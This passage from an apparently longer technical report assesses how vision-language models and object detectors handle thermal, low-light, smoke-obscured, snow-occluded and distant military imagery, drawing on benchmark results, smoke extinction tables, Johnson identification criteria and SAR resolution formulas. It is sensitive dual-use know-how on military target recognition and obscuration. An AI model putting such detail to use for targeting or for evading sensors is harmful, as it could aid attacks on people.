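| 8 hours after sunset, engine off | 8 °C | 8 °C | 11 °C | Dark tank on brighter ground |
| Soon after the engine starts | 50 °C | 8 °C | 11 °C | Bright patch at the rear, ground nearly as dark as the hull |

The last row also involves gain control. Before the engine starts, the simple formula would spread the three-degree difference between hull and ground over the whole grey scale. After it starts, the scene spans 42 degrees, and that difference takes up only 18 of the 255 steps. The tank is very easy to notice but harder to identify, because its outline has faded.

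A vehicle's thin sheet metal and thick armour cool at different rates, so its parts vanish at different times and the whole vehicle probably rarely disappears at once. Wind, cloud and rain shift the crossover by hours. The contrast fades when the radiation from the vehicle matches that from its background, which can happen at different temperatures if their emissivities differ.

### Which learned cues survive

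Thermal images have no colour, because the sensor records one number per pixel. Camouflage patterns, unit numbers and national markings mostly disappear too, because different paints emit thermal radiation about equally well. Fine texture also fades, because the grain of bark or cloth in a photograph is largely a pattern of light and shade, and because heat spreads through a material and evens out small temperature differences.

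A parked vehicle shades the ground beneath it, and that ground stays cooler for a while after the vehicle drives away. A detector may then find a dark, vehicle-shaped patch in the thermal image where there is no vehicle. A warm engine can also leave a warm patch behind.

As long as there is contrast, a thermal image preserves an object's outline, its context, such as a road or the edge of a wood, and its motion if the model processes video. A web-trained model's success on thermal images probably depends largely on these cues. According to *T-CLIP*, CLIP can recognise objects in thermal images by their contours but often misses the heat itself, and so has trouble telling a car with its engine running from a cold parked one. Operators use thermal cameras to see such differences, since heat can show that a vehicle has recently moved or that a gun has recently fired. A model rarely learns this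 from web captions.

### Seven tests of thermal understanding

*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured what vision-language models can extract from thermal images. It put 55,895 questions to 25 models, which range from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters and include Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the models specialise in charts and were included because many thermal images have a colour bar that must be read like a chart's legend. Two of the three image sets, FLIR and LLVIP, are public and show roads and streets. The third is new and contains over 1,000 pictures of 35 volunteers in offices, laboratories and parks, with a temperature for every pixel.

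The seven tasks get progressively harder. A model first classifies images as thermal or RGB, then does the same with thermal images in changed colours. It counts people, and it finds and reads the colour bar. In the last three tasks, it compares the warmth of body parts, estimates temperatures, and estimates them again from 2, 6 and 10 feet away. The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, before and after fine-tuning on these tasks, and for Gemini 3 Pro and people. Dashes mark tasks for which the paper lists no Gemini score.

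| Task | Measure | Qwen2.5-VL | Fine-tuned | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thermal or RGB (FLIR) | % correct | 99 | 100 | – | 97 |
| 2. The same, in changed colours (FLIR) | % correct | 99 | 100 | – | 98 |
| 3. Counting people (FLIR) | average error | 3.55 | 1.85 | – | 1.73 |
| 4. Finding the colour bar | % correct | 100 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 5. Which of two people is warmer | % correct | 44 | 58 | 74 | 84 |
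| 5. Ranking one person's forehead, nose and chest | % correct | 32 | 56 | 61 | 54 |
| 6. Temperature at a marked point | average error, °C | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 2.73 |
| 6. Temperature of a body part | average error, °C | 2.14 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 2.04 |
| 7. Body part at 10 feet | average error, °C | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.22 |

The total number of questions is a little misleading, because the first three tasks account for 40,000 of them and the comparison of two people has only 155. With 155 questions and a 50% chance of guessing right, a score between about 42% and 58% is hard to tell from guessing. Of the 20 open models without fine-tuning, eight fall in that range, eleven score lower, and only LLaMA 3.2, at 61%, scores higher. Gemini 3 Pro is clearly above the range.

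Counting matters most for a battlefield, and the models' counting errors are almost all undercounts. Qwen2.5-VL was off by 3.55 people per road scene on average, and its average shortfall was 3.51, so it almost never overcounted. An older model, BLIP-2, was short by 4.69 people per image, so the scenes contain at least that many people on average, and Qwen2.5-VL missed up to three quarters of them. Humans also had trouble with these crowded scenes, and Qwen2.5-VL's error was only 0.89 on the LLVIP streets, which have fewer pedestrians. SAM-3, a small model built to outline named objects, had an error of 2.07 on the road scenes, lower than that of every vision-language model without thermal fine-tuning.

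#### Changed colour maps

For the second task, Shrivastava and colleagues showed each thermal image in grey and in four false-colour versions. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, recognised 98% of the FLIR images as thermal in a colour map called Magma, which runs from black through purple to pale yellow. It recognised 13% in Spring, which runs from pink to yellow. It recognised 23% in plain grey, presumably because a grey thermal image looks like a black-and-white photograph. Phi-3 showed the same pattern, with 98% in Magma and 26% in grey. These models seem to have learned that thermal images are purple and orange, as they often are on the web, but military sights commonly show them in white-hot grey.

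Stronger models largely cope with changed colours. Qwen2.5-VL stayed above 97% in every colour map, and the largest InternVL 3 model tested made practically no mistakes. The abstract's statement that models degrade under changed colours is therefore too sweeping. The test is also easier than it sounds, because every image in it is thermal. BLIP-2 labelled nearly everything thermal and scored 93% on the FLIR images, but it scored only 43% on the first task, where half of the images were ordinary photographs. The task only requires models to identify the type of image, so it does not show whether a model can still find a man in a ditch when the operator switches to black-hot.

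#### Answers from the textbook

Some models gave temperatures without using the image. Asked for the temperature of a forehead or chest, MiniCPM-V and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3 sometimes answered 37 °C, the textbook value for the human body, whatever the picture showed. (The same InternVL model had a similar habit when counting people and often answered 11.)

The habit can produce good scores. That InternVL model was wrong by an average of 16 °C at marked points in the image, which may lie on a wall or a sleeve. For body parts at 10 feet, its average error was 0.76 °C, the best result of any model without fine-tuning. Since it could not read the temperature of marked points, it was probably guessing a typical skin temperature rather than measuring it, and that guess was about right for the 35 healthy volunteers. It would fail for anyone whose skin temperature is unusual,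 such as a person who has lain in cold mud for hours.

#### What fine-tuning changed

The paper's abstract reports "only marginal gains" from fine-tuning, but its introduction says that fine-tuning brought performance to near-human levels on several tasks. The tables support the introduction. Fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-VL's error at marked points by almost half and its error for body parts by slightly more than half, which put it ahead of people on both. In counting people, it closed 93% of the gap to human performance on the road scenes and 58% on the LLVIP streets. The exception is comparing two people, where the score rose from 44% to 58%, which is still close to guessing and far below the human score of 84%.

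Prompting had a marginal effect. In a separate experiment, adding a short explanation of thermal imaging to the question raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at telling thermal from RGB on the FLIR images from 71% to 96%. Oddly, the same model scored 99% in the main results without any explanation. The explanation did little for temperature estimates or made them worse. One InternVL model's error at 2 feet rose from 1.0 °C to 2.0 °C.

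Gemini 3 Pro did better than the fine-tuned model on both kinds of comparison, although the paper also states that the fine-tuned model outperformed all the models without fine-tuning. On the comparisons, Gemini's general training seems to have helped it more than fine-tuning helped the small model.

It is uncertain how far the gains would carry over to another camera. Shrivastava and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. They divided the questions into three parts, balanced by task, and rotated the parts so that every question could be used for evaluation. The training and test images therefore came from the same cameras and very probably showed the same 35 people.

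Another experiment suggests that the fine-tuned model's answers partly reflect the usual temperatures in its training data. The researchers digitally warmed or cooled the forehead, nose and chest in each image by 1, 2 or 3 °C and asked the model for the temperature again. If the errors are measured against the altered temperatures, as seems likely, a model that reads the pixels should make about the same error at every setting. Before fine-tuning, the average error was 1.9 °C with 3 degrees of warming and 5.2 °C with 3 degrees of cooling, so the answers stayed high while the image got colder. After fine-tuning, the error rose from 1.4 °C with 1 degree of cooling to 3.0 °C with 3 degrees, so the answers hardly followed the change. Shrivastava and colleagues regard the more even pattern as progress, but they concede that the response is weak and that the answers are still biased towards temperatures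 typical of the dataset.

### Why the gap can look small

In other results, some models do at least as well on thermal images as on RGB images. *Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of yes-or-no questions on which Qwen2.5-VL answered 83.0% correctly for RGB images and 86.3% for thermal ones. InternVL 2.5 also did slightly better on thermal images, but LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo scored 11 and 7 points lower on them.

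This is compatible with the poor counting and comparing above, for two reasons. First, GPT-5.1 proposed separate questions for each type of image, so the thermal questions may simply be easier. People then discarded about a fifth of the questions, including those that could not be answered from the image, which removed the cases where the sensor had lost the information. Second, a yes-or-no question about a scene, such as "Is there a person on the path?", can be answered from an outline and its surroundings, which are still visible in a thermal image. Deciding which of two people is warmer, or how many are standing in a distant group, requires the exact brightness of small regions, and training on photographs does little to teach a model what that brightness means.

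*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) tested 19 models on 1,624 yes-or-no questions about 29 scenes, each photographed in both RGB and thermal. Half of the questions came with only the RGB image, and half came with both images. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 84% on the RGB questions and 61% on those with a thermal image. All the other models except Chameleon also scored lower on the thermal questions. Chameleon did worse than guessing on both sets, largely because it gave no yes or no to 712 of the questions. The two sets also differ in content, with the RGB questions about objects and positions and the thermal ones about the warmest areas, the colour scale or signs of a fault, so the 23-point gap reflects both an unfamiliar kind of image and harder questions.

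Moshtaghi and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a skill as passed only if the model answers all four questions on it correctly for a given scene. GPT-4o falls from 56% to 14% by this measure. The stricter score adds little information, because the drop comes mostly from requiring four correct answers at once. If each answer has a 61% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four will be right in $0.61^4$, or 14%, of cases. The score is still a fair warning for anyone who needs several correct facts about one scene.

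#### Common sense and perception

*IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on common sense. It tested over 40 models with 680 multiple-choice questions on 499 images from 23 infrared datasets, and scored ten abilities separately. Each question had four options, so guessing would yield 25%.

| Ability | Best score | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the type of scene | 96.2 | 94.9 |
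| Common-sense reasoning | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| Reasoning about causes of heat patterns | 98.1 | 94.1 |
| Spotting heat patterns | 81.1 | 76.4 |
| Counting objects | 70.7 | 63.2 |
| Spatial relations between objects | 68.5 | 63.9 |

The models are better at reasoning about infrared scenes than at perceiving them, partly because general knowledge helps with some of the reasoning questions. One sample question asks for the likely purpose of a barrier and offers guiding traffic, blocking access, giving shade and decoration as answers. A sensible person could rule out two of these without seeing the image. Counting and spatial relations, where general knowledge helps less, are the weakest abilities of nearly all the larger models.

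Reasoning before answering did not help much either. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, and found an average gain of 0.34 points. Thinking raised scores by 4 points on each of the two heat-related abilities but lowered them by 5 points on locating objects. Larger models did better, and the link with size was strongest for counting, so perception is improving too.

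Zhang and colleagues did not run matching RGB questions, so they did not directly measure how much of the remaining loss comes from unfamiliarity and how much from missing information. However, they also used an image-editing model to turn each infrared picture into an imitation colour photograph, and had Qwen2.5-VL answer the questions from that alone. Its score rose from 43% to 46% on counting, from 50% to 54% on spatial relations, and from 74% to 81% on recognising actions. The imitation shows nothing that the camera had not recorded, except for any good guesses the editing model may have added, so some of the loss must have come from the look of the image. The gains are modest, and the score on questions about heat patterns fell from 59% to 50% because the imitation no longer shows temperature.

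#### Newer models

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025, are among the newest general models in these tests. Accuracy in comparing two people rose from 57% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, and the temperature error at a marked point fell from 3.3 °C to 1.9 °C. Models released since mid-2026 may well do better. *Beyond Omni* (October 2026) tests a more recent model on Zhang and colleagues' questions without training it on them. But that model had been trained on other thermal images with captions, questions and object locations, so its results cannot show how well a model trained only on web data would do.

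### People need training too

Reading thermal images is a learned skill. In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, people ranked the warmth of a forehead, a nose and a chest correctly only 54% of the time, and they misread the temperature at marked points by 2.7 °C even with the colour bar in view. Human-level performance is therefore a low standard on such tasks, though it is a higher one for counting and for comparing two people.

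A soldier who can recognise a tank in daylight photographs still has to learn where it gets hot, how its engine and exhaust look in thermal images from each side, and how its wheels and tracks warm up as it drives. The US Army's ROC-V (Recognition of Combat Vehicles) training programme teaches the thermal appearance of individual vehicle types. Observers with this kind of training would be the right comparison for automatic target recognition (software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data). None of the four question sets above includes vehicle identification, and Moshtaghi and colleagues deliberately excluded military scenes.

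Trainees, like models, can learn the wrong cues. Suppose every practice image of one tank comes from a single recording, made on a cold morning with the engine running, and every image of another comes from a warm afternoon. A student could pass the test by noticing how bright the ground is. The remedy for both trainees and models is to use images of each vehicle at many times of day, in different weather, and with the engine on and off. A training school can also ask students which features led to their answers, and correct them when they rely on features unrelated to the vehicle.

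## Low light, smoke and distance

Darkness, smoke and distance all reduce the signal that reaches the sensor. Fine-tuning can teach a model what a warm engine looks like, but it cannot restore the lost signal. Simple formulas give the size of each loss, so it is possible to estimate how much an image could show and compare that with what models extract from it.

### Photon noise

Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. Even under perfectly steady light, a pixel therefore collects a slightly different number of them in each exposure. If the average is $N$, the count typically strays from it by $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

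$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio scales with the square root of the amount of light, so four times as much light doubles it. Full moonlight is roughly 400,000 times fainter than full sunlight, which lowers the ratio about 630-fold if the camera's settings stay the same.

Suppose a soldier's jacket reflects 10% less light than the grass behind him. In daylight, a grass pixel collects 10,000 photons and a jacket pixel 9,000. The difference is 1,000 and its noise is $\sqrt{19{,}000}$, or 138, so a single pair of pixels is enough to tell jacket from grass. At dusk, with a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 90, and the difference of 10 is smaller than its noise of 14. Averaging over many pixels helps. If the jacket covers 50 pixels, the difference between its average and that of 50 grass pixels is about five times the noise. At twice the distance,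 the jacket covers only 12 or 13 pixels and the ratio drops to 2.6, because there are fewer pixels to average to make up for the low light.

The camera's electronics also add noise. If this "read noise" is equivalent to $r$ photons, the ratio becomes $N/\sqrt{N + r^2}$. With $r = 5$, read noise hardly matters at 10,000 photons, but at 4 photons it reduces the ratio from 2 to 0.7. A lens with twice the diameter collects four times the light. A longer exposure also collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Turning up the gain brightens both signal and noise. A thermal camera works in the dark, but smoke and distance still affect it.

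### Tests on dark and noisy images

A dark image has low pixel values and a lot of noise. Multiplying all the pixel values brightens the image but doesn't make it less noisy. *DarkQA* (2025) controls brightness and noise separately. It simulates five levels of darkness, from moderate to extreme, in first-person views of rooms, and asks vision-language models about simple visual facts. It also checks whether four low-light enhancement programs help when run on the images first. This is a sensible design for finding out why a model fails in the dark, but a room is easier than a treeline at night, where the objects are also far away.

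How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of models under 133 kinds and degrees of image damage, including noise, blur and weather effects. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend on the image, a mild "glass blur", which jumbles neighbouring pixels, lowered scores by about 8 percentage points on average. Resampling and elastic distortion lowered them the most, by up to 34 points. Changes to brightness or colour often had less effect, even when they looked severe. A model may therefore do better with a dim picture than with one that an operator has enlarged by digital zoom, which resamples the image.

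Saxena and colleagues call current models "semantically strong but spatially fragile". That fits the infrared results, where models reasoned well about scenes but were much weaker at counting and locating objects.

By contrast, *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) concludes that leading models keep performing well under noise. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because that evaluation uses image-captioning datasets. A model can still produce a caption such as "a truck on a road" from a very noisy image, since the truck and road fill much of the picture. Noise makes an object that covers a few dozen pixels far harder to recognize.

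### Smoke and dust

Smoke absorbs light or scatters it out of the line of sight. Each thin slice of a uniform cloud removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so the fraction that gets through the whole cloud is

$$T = \exp(-\alpha\, C L)$$

where $C$ is the concentration in grams per cubic metre and $L$ the length of the path through the cloud in metres. The extinction coefficient $\alpha$, in square metres per gram, expresses how strongly one gram of the smoke blocks a given wavelength. A cloud with 0.05 grams per cubic metre and a depth of 20 metres gives $CL = 1$, and so does a cloud twice as dense and half as deep.

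The US Department of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986) lists coefficients for common military smokes. The table gives rounded values, with transmission at $CL = 1$ in brackets. The values for phosphorus and HC (a smoke made from hexachloroethane) are for air at 50% relative humidity.

| Smoke | Visible light | Thermal, 3–5 µm | Thermal, 8–12 µm |
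|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 4 (2%) | 0.3 (74%) | 0.38 (68%) |
| HC | 3.7 (2.5%) | 0.19 (83%) | 0.03 (97%) |
| Diesel oil | 6 (under 1%) | 0.25 (78%) | 0.02 (98%) |

A thermal camera can see through a diesel cloud that completely hides a vehicle from an ordinary camera. Droplets of a micrometre or less scatter visible light strongly but have little effect on radiation with a wavelength ten times their size. Phosphorus smoke is the exception, transmitting 15% of the longer-wave thermal radiation at $CL = 5$, compared with about 86% for HC smoke. Armies have since added smokes with metal or graphite flakes, which block thermal radiation far better than oil smoke does. Dust from explosions and vehicles contains many particles larger than 10 micrometres, so a thermal camera loses much of its advantage in dust too.

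Phosphorus smoke is also hot. According to the handbook, peak temperatures in the cloud are about 41 to 50 °C ten seconds after a 155 mm shell bursts, and such temperature differences look like clutter or false targets in a thermal imager. A detector could then miss a real vehicle behind the cloud and report a false one inside it.

Phosphorus and HC also produce more smoke in humid air, because their particles absorb water. According to the Department of Defense, one gram of HC filling yields about two grams of smoke at 50% humidity and more than ten at 95%.

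White smoke in sunlight does further damage by scattering light into the camera. If $J$ is the brightness of the object without smoke and $A$ the brightness of the smoke itself, the camera records

$$I = J\,T + A\,(1-T)$$

If smoke with a grey level of 200 transmits 5% of the light from the scene, a tank at grey level 60 appears at 193 and the field behind it, at 120, appears at 196. The smoke reduces the difference between them from 60 levels to 3.

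### Partly hidden vehicles

Leaves, rain and falling snow hide some parts of a vehicle completely and leave others clear. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, measured how this affects CLIP-type models. They collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle classes, from the T-72 to the military truck, and covered each test picture with grey in steps of 5%, from 0% to 100%. They used a block sliding in from one side, six vertical bars, a grid, rain streaks, or snow dots 1 to 3 pixels across. They then divided each model's average accuracy over all the steps by its accuracy on uncovered pictures. A model that lost no accuracy would score 100%, which is impossible in practice because a model can only guess when the picture is fully grey.

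A mid-sized model, PE-Core-L, was right on 81% of the uncovered pictures. It scored 81% on the robustness measure with bars and 79% with the sliding block, but only 62% with rain and 60% with snow. When about 80% of the picture was covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points with bars and by 60.2 points with rain.

The likely reason is that the model's image encoder first cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels wide. Bars leave some patches intact, but snow dots covering a fifth of the picture hit almost every patch. Heat maps show the effect in an older CLIP model, whose attention had already begun to shift from the vehicle to the background at 20% rain.

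Yet fine snow removes rather little information, and a person can still make out a tank through the dots because its large shapes survive. Most of this loss therefore probably comes from unfamiliarity, and better training should reduce it. Network design matters too. A convolutional CLIP model, which starts from small neighbourhoods of the picture, and a transformer, which compares all the patches from the start, both scored 34.8% on uncovered pictures. In snow, the convolutional model's robustness score was 38% and the transformer's was 60%. The largest model in the study, with 1.88 billion parameters, scored 88.5% on uncovered pictures and 71% for robustness in snow.

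Fine-tuning on a few vehicle pictures raised accuracy but lowered the robustness score. The last column is the product of these two reported figures, which gives the average accuracy over all levels of snow.

| Version of CLIPA-L | Accuracy, uncovered | Robustness in snow | Average accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Only the final classifier trained | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
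| Whole model fine-tuned | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |

Training only the final classifier gained nothing on average in snow, and at 30% cover it was worse than no training at all (43.1% against 49.1%). Fine-tuning the whole model was at least as accurate as zero-shot use at every level of snow. Its robustness score is lower only because it had more accuracy to lose, as van Woerden and colleagues acknowledge. (Their abstract puts the accuracy in the middle row at 88.0%, which would change little.)

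Each test was run only once, with about 30 pictures per class. The pictures came from public sources, so CLIP may have trained on some of them. Grey dots are also a crude imitation of weather. A harder test would use vehicles that are both hidden and far away.

### Pixels on the object

A camera with $n$ pixels across and a field of view $\theta$ covers, at distance $R$,

$$\text{metres per pixel} = \frac{2R\tan(\theta/2)}{n}$$

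At 2 km, a sensor with 640 pixels across a 6-degree field of view covers 0.33 m per pixel. A vehicle 2.3 m high and 6.5 m long, seen from the side, is 7 pixels high and about 20 long. A standing man is 5 or 6 pixels tall and one or two wide. Doubling the distance halves each dimension, which leaves a quarter of the pixels.

How many are enough? The classic answer comes from John Johnson, who worked at a US Army laboratory and published his criteria in 1958. He had observers look at military objects through image intensifiers, and at patterns of dark and light bars with the same contrast. He then counted how many pairs of bars ("cycles") the observers could just resolve across the object's smallest dimension when they succeeded half the time. A cycle needs at least two pixels. Later Army models added a curve for the probability of success,

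$$P = \frac{r^{E}}{1+r^{E}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,r$$

where $r$ is the number of cycles available divided by the number needed for 50%. The last column applies it to the 7-pixel vehicle, which has 3.5 cycles.

| Task | Cycles for 50% | Pixels for 50% | Chance at 7 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (something is there) | 1 | 2 | over 99% |
| Recognition (a tank, not a lorry) | 4 | 8 | 39% |
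| Identification (a T-72, not a Leopard 2) | 6.4 | 13 | 13% |

On these figures, the observer would almost certainly notice the vehicle at 2 km, but would need to be within about 1.8 km for an even chance of recognising it and within about 1.1 km for an even chance of identifying it.

In the 1990s, Army modellers revised the criteria by replacing the smallest dimension with the square root of the visible area and lowering the threshold for recognition to 3 cycles. Under the revised criteria, the same vehicle seen from the side has nearly 6 cycles, and its predicted chance of recognition rises above 90%. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and the prediction depends heavily on which version one uses.

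The second revision, in the 2000s, dealt with contrast. Johnson's method considers only the finest pattern that an observer can see, and ignores how clearly the coarser shapes stand out. The newer Targeting Task Performance metric adds up the visible contrast at every level of detail,

$$\phi = \int \sqrt{\frac{C}{C_{\text{min}}(\xi)}}\;d\xi$$

where $C$ is the object's contrast, $\xi$ the fineness of the detail, and $C_{\text{min}}$ the least contrast that an observer can see at that fineness. The sum runs over the details for which $C$ exceeds $C_{\text{min}}$. Smoke lowers $C$, so it reduces the score even when the number of pixels stays the same.

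All these rules describe people looking at a display, and a detector may need more pixels than a person does. Many detectors shrink the image before they process it. If a detector shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, an object that was 7 pixels high becomes just over 2 pixels high.

### Detectors on military footage

A European defence project recorded the STORE dataset, whose videos include small objects, trees, rain and snow. Liezenga and colleagues took 3,316 frames from 80 of these videos. The frames contain 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles, including T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers. The researchers compared eight detector families, six from the fast YOLO series and two based on transformers (RT-DETR and D-FINE). They ran each as downloaded and again after fine-tuning on VisDrone, a dataset of drone pictures from Chinese cities and suburbs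 with no military vehicles.

The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, before and after that training. R50 and R101 are two versions of RT-DETR, and R101 is the larger.

| Detector | From the air | From the ground | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR R50 | 17.5 → 27.1 | 26.9 → 18.9 | 27.1 → 26.7 |
| RT-DETR R101 | 18.7 → 25.8 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 29.3 → 27.3 |
| D-FINE M | 16.9 → 23.4 | 26.2 → 19.9 | 26.2 → 25.7 |
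| YOLO-World X | 15.8 → 19.2 | 28.3 → 14.6 | 27.1 → 20.6 |
| YOLO11 X | 13.3 → 18.8 | 26.7 → 10.6 | 24.5 → 16.9 |

Extra training on pictures of Chinese traffic improved the detection of vehicles and people in aerial views of a French military site, presumably because the pictures showed objects from above. It also worsened detection in the ground-level views that the detectors had already learned. Four fifths of the frames were shot from the ground, so the overall scores fell. The best overall score is still 29.3, from RT-DETR R101 without any extra training.

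Small size was the harder problem. An object is usually classed as small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32), and the vehicle at 2 km covers about 140. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the best score was 58.9 for large objects and 8.1 for small ones. VisDrone training raised RT-DETR R101's score on small objects only from 7.7 to 8.1, although it added 7 points to its aerial score in the table. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the training seems to have overcome the unfamiliar viewpoint and done little about the missing pixels.

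The low score is partly due to the measure, because an error of a pixel or two sharply reduces the IoU of a small box. Detectors also left gun barrels out of their boxes, which lowered the IoU further. Liezenga and colleagues expect that a looser threshold would have given higher and more operationally relevant scores.

The comparison of air and ground still confounds viewpoint with location, and the Norwegian site had snow. The paper does not state whether the frames are visible-light or infrared. It concludes that training on military data is still crucial, but it includes no detector trained on STORE. Training on VisDrone raised RT-DETR R50's score on the aerial frames by 9.6 points, but without a score from training on STORE, the share of the gap this closed cannot be calculated.

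### Small infrared objects

At longer range, a vehicle or drone appears as a faint spot in a thermal image. Finding these spots is a separate research field called infrared small-target detection, in which a program marks the pixels that belong to the object. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Learning based Infrared Small Object Segmentation* why methods developed for ordinary photographs do badly here. A deep network summarises the picture in coarser and coarser steps, and a dim spot is gradually lost in the background. There is also little of the context that helps with most photographs when the picture shows a few blurred spots against a dim sky or sea.

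Infrared small-target detectors can score well on the dataset they were trained on but clearly worse on another. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop using three public datasets of 427, 1,327 and 1,000 images. The table shows results for one strong detector, SCTransNet, on the 1,000-image dataset, IRSTD-1K. The first row comes from Lu and colleagues, who used a different set-up, so the size of the drop is approximate.

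| Training data | Objects found | False-alarm pixels per million |
|---|---|---|
| IRSTD-1K itself | 95.0% | 17 |
| NUDT-SIRST | 83.4% | 53 |
| NUAA-SIRST | 80.1% | 82 |
| Both of the other datasets | 82.3% | 86 |
| Both, with the method of Fu and colleagues | 87.1% | 37 |

These are all infrared images of small objects, so the shift is far milder than the shift from web photographs to thermal images. Even so, the detector missed three to four times as many objects, and false alarms rose at least threefold. Using both outside datasets was no better than using one.

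MPCM, a contrast filter from 2016 that needs no training data, found 79.1% of the objects in IRSTD-1K, with 136 false-alarm pixels per million. DNANet, a neural network trained on a different dataset, NUDT-SIRST, found 80.3%, with 58 false-alarm pixels per million. On unfamiliar data, the network's main remaining advantage over the filter was its lower false-alarm rate.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Fu and colleagues found that the three datasets had similar amplitudes but different phases. Their proposed remedy varies the phases inside the network during training, so that the detector relies less on arrangements specific to one dataset. As the last row shows, this more than halved the false alarms but recovered less than half of the lost detections.

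Training with artificial noise is a less reliable remedy. When Lu and colleagues tried it, false alarms fell from 47 to 30 pixels per million on their own dataset but rose from 17 to 27 on IRSTD-1K. (Their table marks the rise as an improvement.)

### Image enhancement

Software can brighten a dark picture, remove haze or sharpen a distant vehicle, and the result often looks much better. It cannot contain more information about the scene. Let $S$ be the scene, $X$ the image from the sensor and $\hat{X}$ the enhanced version. Because the software computes $\hat{X}$ from $X$ and has no other access to the scene,

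$$I(S;\hat{X}) \le I(S;X)$$

where $I$ here stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If a tank and a lorry produce exactly the same seven-pixel blob, the software must return the same sharp picture for both (or draw at random from the same set of pictures).

The tank in white smoke has a grey level of 193 against a field at 196. Haze removal subtracts the light added by the smoke and divides by the transmission of 0.05, which restores the original difference of 60 levels. But the division also multiplies the noise by 20, so an error of two levels per pixel becomes 40, and the tank is as hard to tell from the noise as it was before.

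Modern enhancers have learned from many images what scenes usually look like, and they fill in whatever the sensor did not record with plausible detail. Because that detail is based on images in general, it is a guess about the particular object in view. An enhancer trained on pictures of tanks may add a turret to a lorry, and a detector or operator would then receive an image with a crisp turret and no sign that software had added it.

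Enhancement can still help a model, since a model does not use all the information in an unfamiliar image. The imitation colour photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on infrared questions in this way. Evaluations should measure whether a model answers more accurately after enhancement, as *DarkQA* sets out to do, because a better-looking image is not evidence of greater accuracy. The original image should also stay available for checking.

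### Several frames over time

Averaging $n$ frames of a still scene uses $n$ times as many photons as a single frame, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and 16 frames give a fourfold gain. The software has to align the frames first, which is difficult when the drone shakes and the object moves independently. Averaging also does not remove errors that repeat in every frame, such as a pixel that always reads too high.

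Falling snow moves between frames, so video can show what a single picture hides. If snow covers a random half of the picture in each frame, only about 3% of the pixels are hidden in all of five frames. The heavy losses that van Woerden and colleagues found in single pictures may therefore be largely avoidable in video. This doesn't help with a smoke screen that stays thick for a minute. Motion also makes small objects easier to detect. At 0.33 m per pixel, a vehicle driving across the view at 10 metres per second moves 30 pixels in a second, while a warm rock stays where it is.

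Most of the published scores come from single frames. Fu and colleagues note that single-frame methods still dominate their field because they need less computing and run in real time, even though several frames provide more context. A drone with a good tracker may therefore do better than these scores indicate.

Small shifts between frames can reveal detail finer than a pixel, because each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, but the lens limits how fine that detail can be. At a thermal wavelength of 10 micrometres, a lens 10 cm wide blurs a point at 2 km into a spot about 24 cm in radius, which is not much finer than the pixel. A rifle and a spade would probably look alike at that distance, however many frames the software combined.

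## Radar images, jamming and lost sensors

The width of a lens limits how much detail a camera can resolve at long range. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) overcomes this limit by using part of an aircraft's flight path as its antenna. It also supplies its own illumination, so it works at night, and its signal passes through cloud and most smoke. But SAR images are formed differently from photographs, and web training data contains very few of them.

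### How a SAR image forms

The radar sends pulses out to one side of the aircraft and times the echoes. It can separate two objects if their distances from the aircraft differ by at least

$$\delta_r = \frac{c}{2B}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. A bandwidth of 500 MHz gives 0.3 m.

Along the flight path, a 1-metre antenna working at a wavelength of 3 cm spreads its beam over about 300 m at a distance of 10 km, which is far too coarse. The radar therefore records the strength and phase of each echo (the phase is the wave's position in its cycle) while the aircraft flies a distance $L$. Software then combines the echoes as if a single antenna of length $L$ had received them all. At distance $R$ and wavelength $\lambda$, this gives a resolution of

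$$\delta_a = \frac{\lambda R}{2L}$$

Flying 500 m gives the radar a resolution of 0.3 m at a distance of 10 km, and flying 1 km gives the same resolution at 20 km. Unlike a camera, the radar can therefore keep its level of detail as the distance grows by flying farther, provided the echoes stay strong enough.

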